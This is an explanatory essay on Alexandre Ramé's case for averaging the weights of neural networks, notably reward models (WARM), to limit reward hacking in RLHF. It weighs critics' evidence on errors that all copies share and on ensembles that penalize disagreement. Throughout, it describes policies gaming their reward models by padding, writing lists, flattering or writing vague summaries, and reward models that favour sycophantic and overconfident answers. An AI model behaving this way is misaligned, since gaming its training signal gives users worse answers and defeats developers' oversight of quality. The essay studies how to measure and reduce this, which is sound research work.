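# Alexandre Ramé's case for model merging in AI alignment, and its critics

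## Ramé's argument and the condition for averaging weights

Weight averaging, also known as model merging, combines several neural networks of the same architecture into one by averaging each of their parameters. The merged network is no larger or slower than any of the originals. In *Model Merging*, a tutorial for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone trace the method to optimization research of the late 1980s. Companies now use it on large language models, and Cohere used it to help build Command A, its model for businesses.

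Alexandre Ramé, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that weight averaging can also be useful in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Ramé first worked on image recognition, the subject of much of a doctoral thesis at Sorbonne Université. Ramé then joined Google DeepMind as a student researcher to try weight averaging on reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training.

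*Diverse and Efficient Ensembling of Deep Networks*, the slides from Ramé's thesis defence in October 2023, presents combining diverse networks as a general-purpose defence against differences between training and use. One such difference is distribution shift, where a network meets data unlike its training data, as when a cancer detector moves to a new hospital. Another is a misspecified reward, where a developer trains a model toward a score that does not fully match what people want. Running many networks side by side takes a lot of compute. Ramé claims that averaging their weights gives the benefit of the group for the compute needed to run one network. The thesis already applied the idea to language models trained on different rewards (rewarded soups). Ramé and colleagues later extended it to reward models (WARM) and to a repeated cycle of training and merging language models (WARP).

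### Reward models and reward hacking

Developers of chatbots usually finish training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They start with a language model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers. To improve it further they need a score for answers that nobody has written in advance. So they show raters two answers to the same prompt, record which one the rater prefers, and train a second network, the reward model, on many such pairs. The reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). Its training minimizes

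−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 3 points higher, the loss is only 0.05. The language model, now known as the policy, then learns by trial and error to write answers that earn high scores.

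But the reward model only stands in for the raters. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) explain that answers usually improve for a while, but then the policy exploits loopholes, and the score keeps rising while the answers become padded, ungrammatical or flattering. They trace this problem, called reward hacking, to two weaknesses. First, as training proceeds, the policy's text looks less and less like the answers in the preference data, so the reward model has to score answers under distribution shift. Second, the preferences are noisy. The raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

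Ramé bases his analogy on distribution shift. A reward model scoring a policy's latest output, like the cancer detector in the new hospital, is working with data that differs from its training data, so methods that help the detector might help the reward model too.

### Why averaging should reduce error

The traditional way to combine M networks is a prediction ensemble, which runs all of them on the same input and averages their outputs. This requires M forward passes per input and memory for M sets of weights, while weight averaging requires only one pass and one set of weights.

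A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of several networks need not give similar answers to averaging their predictions. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the DiWA method, shows that the answers are similar when the networks' weights are close to their average. Each network's weights equal the average plus a displacement. For small displacements, the output changes almost in proportion to the displacement. The M displacements sum to zero by the definition of an average, so these proportional changes cancel when the predictions are averaged. The remaining difference between the merged network and the prediction ensemble grows with the square of the distance between the weights and their average.

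An error formula for ensembles then carries over. In the thesis slides Ramé gives it as

error ≈ bias + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M.

If the training were repeated many times with different random choices, bias would be the error of the average prediction over all those runs. The full version squares this term. Variance measures how far a single run strays from that average, and covariance measures how far two runs stray from it in the same direction.

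Suppose bias is 0.04, variance 0.06 and covariance 0.01. A single network has an error of 0.10, while six networks have an error of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0083, or about 0.058. For these numbers the formula simplifies to 0.05 + 0.05/M, so adding networks can't bring the error below 0.05, and the first few additions bring most of the gain. If the runs were less diverse, with a covariance of 0.03, the error with six networks would be 0.075.

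Whether this helps in practice depends on which term is large. Ramé and colleagues prove that variance grows as the test inputs move away from the training inputs, for example from photographs to sketches, under an idealization that treats a very wide network as a simple statistical model. In their analysis, bias grows when the relation between input and label changes. Averaging does not reduce bias, and they show that weight averaging fails on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training but misleads at test time. For reward models, then, the argument applies only to mistakes that differ from run to run.

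The evidence for the favourable case comes from DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections. Each collection contains several domains, such as clip art, product pictures and photographs, and the experimenter trains on all but one and tests on that one. The DiWA recipe is close to an ordinary hyperparameter search. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of one ImageNet-pretrained network, using different learning rates, data orders and other settings, and then averaged the weights of all 20, whereas a practitioner would normally keep only the best copy. In the stronger version of their setup, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 65.6%, a prediction ensemble of the 20 networks 67.2%, and the merged network 67.6%. Averaging 60 networks raised accuracy to 68.0%. These gains are modest, but many methods more elaborate than DiWA had made little progress on the benchmark.

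*Model Ratatouille* (2022), a follow-up by Ramé, Kartik Ahuja and others, sought more diversity among the copies. Each copy trained on a different auxiliary dataset before the target task, so the copies shared their pretraining but started the target task with different weights. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.1% on the OfficeHome collection and from 51.4% to 51.8% on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs.

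### Linear mode connectivity

All of this presupposes that the average of several good networks is itself a good network. The formal name of the condition is linear mode connectivity. For two sets of weights φ₁ and φ₂ and every λ between 0 and 1, Ramé and colleagues state it in *WARM* as

Acc( (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ ) ≥ (1 − λ) Acc(φ₁) + λ Acc(φ₂),

where Acc is accuracy on a test set. If one network scores 70% and the other 74%, the network halfway between them must score at least 72%. Researchers often picture the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, as a landscape over all possible weights. Two connected networks lie in the same basin. Where the condition fails, a ridge or "barrier" of high loss separates them, and the average may land on top of it.

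Networks trained separately from scratch generally fail the test, partly because of symmetry. Reordering a layer's hidden units, and their connections to match, does not change what the network computes. Suppose unit 1 detects edges and unit 2 detects colour in one network, and the reverse is true in another. Both networks work, but averaging their weights gives two units that each respond to a mix of edges and colour.

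Pretraining removes much of this freedom, because every copy starts with the same units performing the same functions. In the standard reference, *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Behnam Neyshabur, Hanie Sedghi and Chiyuan Zhang found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up in one flat basin, with no barrier on the straight line between them. Networks that start from the same random weights and then train separately still end up with barriers between them, so the copies must first share enough training for the main features to settle.

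This condition requires networks to stay close, but they must also differ to lower the covariance in the error formula. In the DiWA paper, Ramé and colleagues account for this conflict with a fourth term in the formula, "locality", which measures the distance between the average and its farthest ingredient. Ramé's thesis slides omit this term but list connectivity as a separate requirement. In the experiments, more diversity meant a larger gain from averaging when the differences between runs were moderate. But with extreme hyperparameters, or with a different random classification layer in each copy, the merged network could do worse than its ingredients.

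### When a shared start is not enough

Ramé reports in his slides that linear mode connectivity held in every scenario he considered in his thesis, for both text and images and for both supervised and reinforcement learning. Other researchers had already found exceptions.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared copies of BERT, a pretrained text network from Google, that were fine-tuned on the same task with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which fixed the initial values of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples. One of the tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, but a diagnostic test set shows that some of them answered yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words. Those copies would answer that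 "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared the cat".

Juneja and colleagues took the five copies that did best on the diagnostic set and the five that did worst, and measured the loss along the straight lines between them. The loss stayed low between copies in the same group but often rose to a barrier between copies in different groups, even on ordinary test data. Clustering the networks by barrier height predicted their performance on the diagnostic set. They found similar clusters in a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, where they also tracked the networks during training. Copies near the border between clusters sometimes crossed over, but those deep inside the word-matching cluster moved further in, so longer training would not have brought them into the other cluster.

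BERT is small by current standards, and on a third task, judging grammar, outlying networks were extremely rare. Still, the BERT results cast some doubt on Ramé's argument, because a reward model is built in much the same way, from a pretrained language model with a new linear layer on top. The inequality did hold between the reward models that Ramé and colleagues later tested for *WARM*, on a summarization task.

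Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied the question by planting shortcuts in training images. To each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, they added a small box whose position revealed the correct label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box and largely ignored the picture, while networks trained without boxes relied on the picture. The researchers could join the two kinds of network by a curved path of low loss, but not by a straight one, even after reordering the hidden units. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks cannot be joined by a straight path of low loss, even after accounting for symmetries, they rely on different features of the input. They note that the reverse is not always true, because networks that use different features can sometimes be joined by such a path.

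Their fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to averaging. They took a network trained on images of which 60% contained the box, and fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. After fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, the network classified box-free images with 75.7% accuracy, but it still relied on the box. Its accuracy fell to 23.6% when they put the boxes back in random positions. When they kept the box and swapped the picture behind it, the network gave the answer indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network generally stayed connected to the original and kept its shortcut.

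Starting every copy from the same weights can therefore fall short in two ways. The copies may still end up in different basins after fine-tuning, as in the BERT experiments, and then their average performs poorly. They may also stay in one basin because fine-tuning has not changed the habits they inherited, in which case averaging works but every copy has the same fault. Lubana and colleagues suggest that their analysis could help explain the limits of averaging methods, and cite DiWA as one such method.

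### Repairs, and how they have held up

The recipe in Ramé's papers includes several precautions against broken connectivity, one of which is linear probing. This means training the new classification layer alone, with the rest of the network frozen, and then starting every copy from the result. Without this step, the layer's random values send arbitrary corrections back into the pretrained network early in fine-tuning and distort it differently in each run. In the DiWA results, the weight average of 20 networks with random classification layers scored 66.8%, slightly below the prediction ensemble's 67.1%. With linear probing, the weight average scored 67.6% and the ensemble 67.2%. Ramé writes in his slides on *WARM* that weight averaging matches or beats ensembling "except when no linear probing".

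Linear probing might well have prevented some of the splits that Juneja and colleagues saw, since their copies differed in the layer that linear probing trains. But the copies also differed in the order of their training data, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. Linear probing does little against inherited shortcuts. When Lubana and colleagues tested linear probing followed by fine-tuning on their box images, the network still classified by the box rather than the picture 70.7% of the time.

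The recipe also keeps hyperparameters within a mild range. Later work supports this but suggests that the range can be too mild. In *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) find that the benefit of merging depends on how noisy the training was, measured as the learning rate divided by the product of the batch size and one minus the momentum. Averaging gains nothing when too little noise leaves the copies nearly identical, and too much noise makes them impossible to merge. In one comparison on small images, networks trained at a learning rate of 0.2 gained 1.2 points from merging, compared with 0.2 points for networks trained at 0.01, although both scored about 75% alone. For fine-tuning from a pretrained image network, a moderate learning rate produced the best merged models.

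The complication is mixed learning rates, which DiWA and WARM both use as a source of diversity. When Zhang and colleagues merged networks trained at different rates, those trained at the highest rate combined worst with all the others, and the best results came from pairs with similar, moderately high rates. The two networks in each pair had learned different tasks, so the finding may not fully apply to copies trained on the same task, but it suggests that varying the learning rate is a risky way to get diversity.

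A third precaution is to choose which networks to average. DiWA has a variant that ranks the networks by validation accuracy and adds each one only if the averaged network improves. This helped when a few bad runs made the average worse. But the validation images come from the training domains, so selection can mislead when the test domain is different. On TerraIncognita, *Model Ratatouille* scored 49.2% with selection and 51.8% without. Selection is still used for language models. Meta's *Souper-Model* (2025), for example, picks candidates by their benchmark results and gives them unequal weights in the average.

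If two networks have already drifted apart, one could reorder the hidden units of one to match the other before averaging, since reordering doesn't change a network's behaviour. Ramé's thesis slides report "poor results" from this. Juneja and colleagues' matching procedure also found no reordering that improved on the original order, which suggests that the basins really were separate. More recent results are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found independently trained image networks easier to align when training had used a larger learning rate. Raffel and colleagues point out that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have further symmetries that reordering alone does not cover. *Leveraging parameter space symmetries for reasoning skill transfer in LLMs*, from Capital One, uses these symmetries to align two language models by reordering, rotation and rescaling,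 then adds the weight changes that gave one model its reasoning skill to the other. On hard reasoning benchmarks, this consistently beat the same transfer without alignment. Ramé's 2023 verdict was fair for reordering as it then stood, but it looks too pessimistic for aligning networks in general.

Ramé also claims that averaging becomes easier as models grow. The tutorial by Raffel and colleagues partly supports this. It cites experiments in which larger merged networks came closer to a single network trained on all the tasks, and others in which performance fell as more tasks were merged. Those experiments merge specialists in different tasks, which is harder than merging reward models trained on the same preferences, so the benefit of size probably carries over. But it is little evidence about whether large models also split into separate basins, as BERT did.

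Long reinforcement-learning runs are the least settled case. The locality term grows as training moves the weights further from their common start, and a long run has more time to move them. Zhang and colleagues used only supervised training and describe none of their experiments as truly large-scale. The nearest evidence is the Capital One work, which found that transfer by simple addition often suffers once models have diverged during training, but that alignment recovers some of the loss. Reward models are less exposed to this problem than policies are, because their training is a comparatively short supervised fine-tuning.

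## Averaging reward models to limit reward hacking

In January 2024 Ramé and colleagues introduced WARM (weight averaged reward models), which replaces the single reward model in RLHF with one made by averaging the weights of several, and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

Ramé and his colleagues average reward models to address distribution shift and noisy preference labels, the two problems they blame for reward hacking. Distribution shift can reinforce itself because a reward model tends to give more extreme scores to unfamiliar text, and a policy trained to maximize those scores then writes even less familiar text. The label noise comes partly from raters who are tired or lack the expertise to judge the answers, and who go by length, bullet points or politeness instead.

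Developers already had ways to limit the damage. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from a reference model's, keeps the policy near its starting point, but a strong penalty also stops it from improving. Developers can also collect new preferences as the policy changes, but this is expensive. A prediction ensemble of reward models also helps, but it takes a lot of computation to run, as described earlier.

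### How WARM works

The process starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The developer adds a linear layer that turns the model's internal features into a score, and trains that layer alone (the linear probing described earlier). M copies of the result then train on the same preference data, each seeing it in a different order and with slightly different settings. In the experiments the learning rate was 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001, and dropout, the share of units that training randomly switches off, was 5% or 10%. The developer averages the M sets of weights,

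φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M,

and trains the policy against this one network by reinforcement learning.

Ramé and colleagues made ten runs, ranked them by accuracy and averaged only the best M.

They also tried a variant called Baklava, which gives the runs different starting points. The language model's earlier training on good summaries lasted 12,000 steps, and they saved checkpoints after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. Each reward model started from one of these checkpoints, with the same probed layer on top. They named the variant after the diamond-shaped pastry because the training paths form a diamond in a diagram, spreading out from one pretrained model and meeting again at the average. *Model Ratatouille* also varied the starting points, but it needed extra datasets, whereas Baklava uses checkpoints from a run the developer has to do anyway. Reward models started from the 8,000-step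 and 12,000-step checkpoints still satisfied linear mode connectivity. Starting from much earlier checkpoints would have hurt accuracy badly.

The team also tried averaging several checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which takes less compute. This worked less well because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar to add much. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier studies show that even reward models from separate runs with different seeds can make the same errors once a policy optimizes against them.

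### Why averaging might filter out noise

The error formula from the previous section treats weight averaging as a lower-compute substitute for a prediction ensemble, so it can't explain why averaging sometimes does better than the ensemble. Ramé and colleagues offer a simplified theory of the difference, using a set-up from Yong Lin and others.

Suppose the correct label y is either +1 or −1, and the input contains several features that each predict the label. Feature j is a vector zʲ that appears in the input as y·zʲ plus a little noise. For each training run, let fʲ be 1 if the run learns to use feature j, which happens with probability pⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

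The network has two layers. The first passes on only the features that the run has learned. The second gives weight zʲ to each of those features and no weight to the others. So fʲ enters the score twice, once through each layer:

r(x) ≈ y · Σⱼ fʲ · fʲ · |zʲ|².

A prediction ensemble averages this whole expression over many runs. Because fʲ is always 0 or 1, fʲ · fʲ equals fʲ, and its average is pⱼ. Weight averaging instead averages each layer separately, which gives pⱼ in the first layer and pⱼ in the second, and the merged network then multiplies the two:

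prediction ensemble: y · Σⱼ pⱼ · |zʲ|²

weight average: y · Σⱼ pⱼ² · |zʲ|².

Suppose 90% of runs learn a useful feature and 20% learn a noise feature, with vectors of equal length. The ensemble weights the features 0.9 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.5. The weight average squares these fractions to 0.81 and 0.04, a ratio of about 20. The noise feature has little influence on the merged network because few runs have it in both layers. With L layers and similar assumptions at each, the exponent becomes L, so three layers would raise the ratio to about 91.

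The theory makes strong assumptions. The features must be orthogonal, meaning that none overlaps with another, and each run must use a feature fully or not at all. Feature j must also be in the same place in every network, which the shared initialization is meant to ensure. Finally, the theory assumes unlimited training data and infinitely many runs. The number of runs matters a good deal in practice, because with M runs the expected weight of a feature is p² + p(1 − p)/M. For the two features above, the ratio of their expected weights is about 7 with two runs and about 12 with six.

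Even if all this holds, p measures only how reliably training finds a feature, not whether the feature indicates quality. Averaging would preserve a bias that every run learns, and it would weaken a subtle sign of a good summary that one run in five picks up, just as it weakens noise.

Ramé and colleagues add that a reward model with fewer run-specific quirks should give similar scores to similar answers, and that this smoothness makes reinforcement learning more stable. They cite earlier literature for this but do not test it themselves.

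### The swapped-label test

To compare weight averaging with prediction ensembling under label noise, the team swapped the labels on 25% of the training pairs, marking the worse summary as the better one. They trained reward models on this data, combined them in pairs using each method, and measured accuracy on four kinds of data.

| Data | Weight averaging compared with a prediction ensemble |
|---|---|
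| Training pairs with swapped labels | Clearly lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly lower |
| New pairs similar to the training data | Similar or slightly higher |
| New pairs under distribution shift | Higher |

The low score on swapped labels is a good sign, because a reward model can agree with a wrong label only by memorizing it or making a mistake. The pattern fits the theory. The averaged model memorizes less of the training set and does relatively better the further the test data is from that set. Other pairs of reward models gave the same pattern.

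The gain is small, though. In the paper's main example, single and combined reward models all have accuracies between roughly 70.8% and 71.6% on the shifted data. The test also used random errors, but human raters make systematic ones, such as favouring longer answers, which a reward model can learn like any other feature. The result is therefore better evidence about careless labelling than about biased labelling.

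### The summarization experiments

The main experiments used a standard dataset for writing short summaries of Reddit posts. Versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had written the summaries in the training pairs. A large Google model, used in place of human raters, chose the better summary in each pair. In slides on the project, Ramé gives the sizes as 340 billion parameters for this labeler, 8 billion for the policy and 1 billion for each reward model. The test set contained 92,000 pairs of summaries written by Google's own models at various stages of training, to create a distribution shift. Single reward models scored about 76% on it.

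The team measured success in two ways. First, they rated each summary with a "control" reward model, which was larger than the others, had different pretraining, and scored 80.1% on the shifted test set. The policy was not training to maximize this rating, so a fall in it revealed reward hacking. Second, they had the AI labeler compare summaries from two policies and calculated a win rate.

The simpler experiments used best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training. A language model writes N summaries of a post, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The team tried N up to 8 with one language model and up to 1,000 with another. By the control score, averaging two reward models beat both the prediction ensemble of the same two and each one alone, and averaging six did better still. WARM's choices won up to 92.5% of comparisons against a summary picked at random. In one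 experiment, the reward model ranked second for accuracy chose better summaries than the one ranked first. This supports averaging, since a developer who keeps only one reward model can't be sure which to choose.

Best-of-N is a mild test of reward hacking because it shifts the output distribution only slightly. Picking the best of N samples produces a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 5.9 for N = 1,000. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the KL divergence reached the hundreds.

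There, the control score rose at first and then collapsed. Averaging more reward models raised the peak and delayed the collapse. Two averaged reward models again did better than a prediction ensemble of two, which showed reward hacking early. WARM still did better when 25% of the training labels were swapped. It also worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model did, so the policy could move further from its starting point.

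After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with six averaged reward models won 99.8% of comparisons against the supervised model it started from. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward model did almost as well, winning 98.5% according to Ramé's slides. A more useful figure is the averaged-reward policy's 79.4% win rate against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model.

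Averaging all ten reward models delayed the collapse further, making longer training safer, but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the last four models, which were less accurate, limited the average's performance.

### Weaknesses in the design

The biggest weakness is that the same AI labeler produced the training preferences and decided the win rates, so the experiments cannot detect flaws in its preferences. If it prefers confident summaries to accurate ones, for example, the reward models learn that preference, the policy satisfies it, and the labeler counts the result as a win.

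The control reward model is not an independent check either. On the paper's discussion page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research, one of the authors told a reader that the control model was trained on the same dataset as the others. Its size and pretraining were different, so it can expose quirks of the small reward models, but its labels came from the same source. WARM also came out ahead in a further best-of-N experiment, but there the control model both labelled the training data and provided the final scores.

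Using the labeler as the standard makes sense because studying reward hacking requires a standard that researchers can consult cheaply and that the reward model copies imperfectly. The experiments show that WARM's copy of the labeler is harder to exploit. Ramé and colleagues also cite evidence that the labeler agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, though they acknowledge that human judgments would have been better.

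The choice of reward models raises a smaller problem. The team ranked the ten runs by accuracy on the shifted test set, whose summaries came partly from models that had already been through RLHF. A developer normally lacks labelled examples of what a future policy will write, so this ranking may make both WARM and the single reward model it beat look better than they would in practice. It did not obviously favour WARM, since the single model was the best of the ten by the same ranking.

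The comparison with prediction ensembles is also incomplete. Because of compute constraints, the team tested ensembles of only two reward models, so the experiments don't show how an ensemble of six would have compared with an average of six.

Finally, Ramé and colleagues did all their reinforcement learning on one task. The version published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2024 adds a test on Anthropic's preference data for helpful and harmless answers. They confirmed that the reward models could be averaged without losing accuracy. They also merged a reward model trained only on helpfulness with one trained only on harmlessness, and the merged model could judge both. But they did not train a policy on this data.

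### Later tests by other researchers

Yuchun Miao and colleagues have tested WARM twice on chatbots of 7 to 8 billion parameters, both times against their own method, InfoRM, a reward model designed to discard information in an answer that doesn't help predict the preference. GPT-4 compared the answers of a policy trained with InfoRM to those of policies trained with other reward models. Miao's team didn't compare WARM with the ensemble directly, but the results of each against InfoRM allow an indirect comparison.

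The first test, in *InfoRM* (2024), covered one chatbot and four sets of prompts, including the Reddit summaries. The second, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), covered four language models and four sets of prompts. The table gives InfoRM's average lead (its win percentage minus its loss percentage), so a smaller lead means a stronger competitor.

| Test | Lead over a single reward model | Lead over WARM | Lead over a prediction ensemble |
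|---|---|---|---|
| *InfoRM* | 41 | 25 | 29 |
| *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* | 54 | 43 | 28 |

WARM beat a single reward model in all four comparisons in the first test and in 13 of 16 in the second. These results support the central claim on new tasks and with a judge that had not labelled the training data. The results against ensembles conflict. WARM beat one ensemble on three of the four prompt sets in 2024, but in 2025 it lost all 16 comparisons to another that only averages its members' scores. The 2024 ensemble also lowered the reward when its members disagreed.

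These results should be read with some caution because Miao and colleagues had an interest in showing that InfoRM beat its competitors and less reason to tune WARM carefully. They also seem to have run WARM without a KL penalty in the second test, since they list the penalty as a separate variant of the single reward model. Ramé's team used one in every reinforcement-learning run. On the eight comparisons with safety-related prompts, a single reward model with the penalty did much better than WARM, so the missing penalty may have hurt WARM's results considerably. The missing penalty is less likely to explain the gap between WARM and the ensemble, which apparently ran without it too. The claim that averaging improves on a single reward model has held up fairly well, but the claim that it beats an ensemble has not.

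## Errors the reward models share, and how other remedies compare

The main objection to averaging reward models is that it removes only the errors that differ from run to run. If every reward model overrates long summaries, so will their average. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues use the same example and concede that the merged model would probably overrate long summaries too. They suggest that developers may then need other methods, such as retraining the last layer.

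Their own theory implies that weight averaging gives an error shared by every run more relative influence than a prediction ensemble does. A feature that a run learns with probability p gets weight p in a large ensemble and p² in a large weight average. Suppose every run learns to reward length (p = 1), 60% of runs learn to check whether the summary covers the main point (p = 0.6), and the two features are equally strong. Length then outweighs coverage by 1/0.6, or 1.67 to 1, in the ensemble and by 1/0.36, or 2.78 to 1, in the weight average. With six runs instead of infinitely many, the ratio in the weight average is still 2.5 to 1.

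This can change which summary scores higher. For example, 60% of runs might also learn a second quality feature, accuracy. If a short summary is better than a long one on both quality features, the ensemble scores the short one higher, by 1.2 to 1, while the weight average scores the long one higher, by 1 to 0.72. These figures depend on the theory's strong assumptions, and the swapped-label experiment doesn't test them, because its label errors were random.

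### What different pretraining adds

A month before *WARM* appeared, another Google team published *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a study of which errors reward models share. The team pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in random seed, which determined their initial weights and the sample of text they saw. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models scored the quality of Reddit summaries (a task WARM also used), the helpfulness of an assistant's answers, and the faithfulness of news summaries to the original article.

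The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. For the Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when the team used them to choose answers. Each model picked the best of 64 summaries, and the others then scored its pick. The pick averaged 2.88 from the model that chose it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Reward models that share their pretraining therefore share some mistakes, and their agreement makes a flawed answer look better than it is.

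The team next built prediction ensembles of five reward models and used their average score to pick the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the picks above the supervised model's ordinary output.

| Reward model | Reddit summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
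| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Different pretraining accounts for a little over half of the total gain on summaries and just under a third on helpful answers. Pretraining differences mattered more in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, policies trained for helpfulness scored −0.35 when trained against a single reward model, 0.04 against an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 1.22 against one with different pretraining. With a penalty four times as strong, all three scored between 1.4 and 1.5.

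Weight averaging cannot use this more diverse kind of ensemble. Separately pretrained networks lack linear mode connectivity, so averaging their weights gives a useless model. Baklava's varied starting points all come from one pretraining run. Ramé and colleagues list the need for shared pretraining as a limitation, since a prediction ensemble can combine even different architectures. Neither team compared a merged reward model with an ensemble of differently pretrained ones, so it is unclear how much WARM loses. Few developers could afford to pretrain five large models for this, but they could build reward models on open models from several companies.

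Even the diverse ensembles did not stop reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that the policies developed under every member of the ensemble and under the ensemble itself:

- Policies trained for helpfulness came to write about half their answers as lists.
- Policies trained on Reddit posts doubled the length of their summaries, and also the length of the passages they copied from the post.
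- Policies trained for faithfulness wrote ever shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is hard to contradict.

The reward models all came to overrate lists, although the raters had shown no preference for them. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all be wrong in the same direction about text far from their training data. Cleaner labels alone would probably not have prevented the overrating.

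A prompted language model that had not seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than the large reward model, which was trained on that data. WARM's control reward model shared this weakness, so it may have missed some of the hacking.

### Disagreement as a warning signal

A prediction ensemble produces several scores for each answer, and a wide spread between them suggests that the answer is unfamiliar. A merged model produces one score, so this information is lost. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put the spread to use by training the policy on

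mean score − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose five reward models give answer A scores of 7, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and all give answer B a score of 2.5. The plain mean prefers A, by 3 to 2.5. But the variance for A is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its score drops to 1 and B wins. The team also tried a simpler rule, which takes the lowest of the five scores, and it too would choose B.

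In their experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, stood in for the true standard. It labelled the training pairs for much smaller reward models, and in some runs the team swapped 25% of the labels. They then used the smaller models' combined scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With swapped labels, the true score eventually fell when they averaged the models' scores, but not when they used the lowest score or penalized disagreement between the models. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of 0.2, which did reduce performance.

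Coste and colleagues are more optimistic than Eisenstein and colleagues, concluding that cautious ensembles can effectively counter reward hacking. Part of the difference is that Coste and colleagues use a large reward model to define the truth, so any flaw it shares with the small ones counts as correct. Penalizing disagreement also doesn't correct a shared error. If five models all give a bad answer a score of 7, the variance is zero and there is no penalty.

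In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues respond to the case for ensembles by arguing that they require more computation, which matters more as developers move to larger reward models. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues for the claim that a plain average of scores often does about as well as formulas that account for disagreement among the models.

The second reply is only partly right. Eisenstein and colleagues did find small differences between formulas, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. But the plain mean failed in Coste and colleagues' test with noisy labels, one of the two problems WARM is meant to solve. WARM might have done better there, though neither group tested it. The closest evidence is Miao and colleagues' first comparison, in which WARM did slightly better than an ensemble that penalized disagreement.

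The reply about computing resources has weakened since 2024, because the members of an ensemble need not be complete networks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one network with three scoring layers, which performed about as well as three separate reward models when judged by a larger reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which a second design, with small sets of added weights on a shared network, resisted reward hacking better than separate scoring layers. Both designs save memory and keep the disagreement signal. However, their members share most of their weights, so they probably have even more errors in common than WARM's ingredients do.

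### How much of the error is shared

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence that many errors recur across runs. If most errors differed between runs, the objection would be minor. They tested five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2, a standard accuracy test. Three came from Skywork and shared a training recipe, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older, weaker model based on the text network DeBERTa.

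All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with such an admission, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When the team added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model had got right without it, the models chose the user's suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The order of the answer options also affected every model's choices.

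The reward models did not share the same length bias. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, as older reward models often do. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

These five models have different base networks and come from three developers, whereas WARM's ingredients differ only in the details of their training. A bias found in all five would very likely appear in every ingredient, and averaging would preserve it. Opposite length biases could partly cancel, but only in a prediction ensemble. Nobody can average the weights of a DeBERTa model with those of a Llama model. WARM ingredients trained on the same data would probably all err in the same direction on length.

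Some caution is needed, because three of the five models share a recipe and the tests mostly use questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues also did not examine how much policies pick up these biases in training, so their results don't show how much reward hacking comes from shared error. But overconfidence and flattery are among the faults that RLHF's critics worry about most, and both look like shared errors. Averaging is therefore better suited to making a reward model less erratic than to correcting what it has learned to reward.

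### Remedies for shared errors

Other remedies target different errors, and most of them can be combined with averaging.

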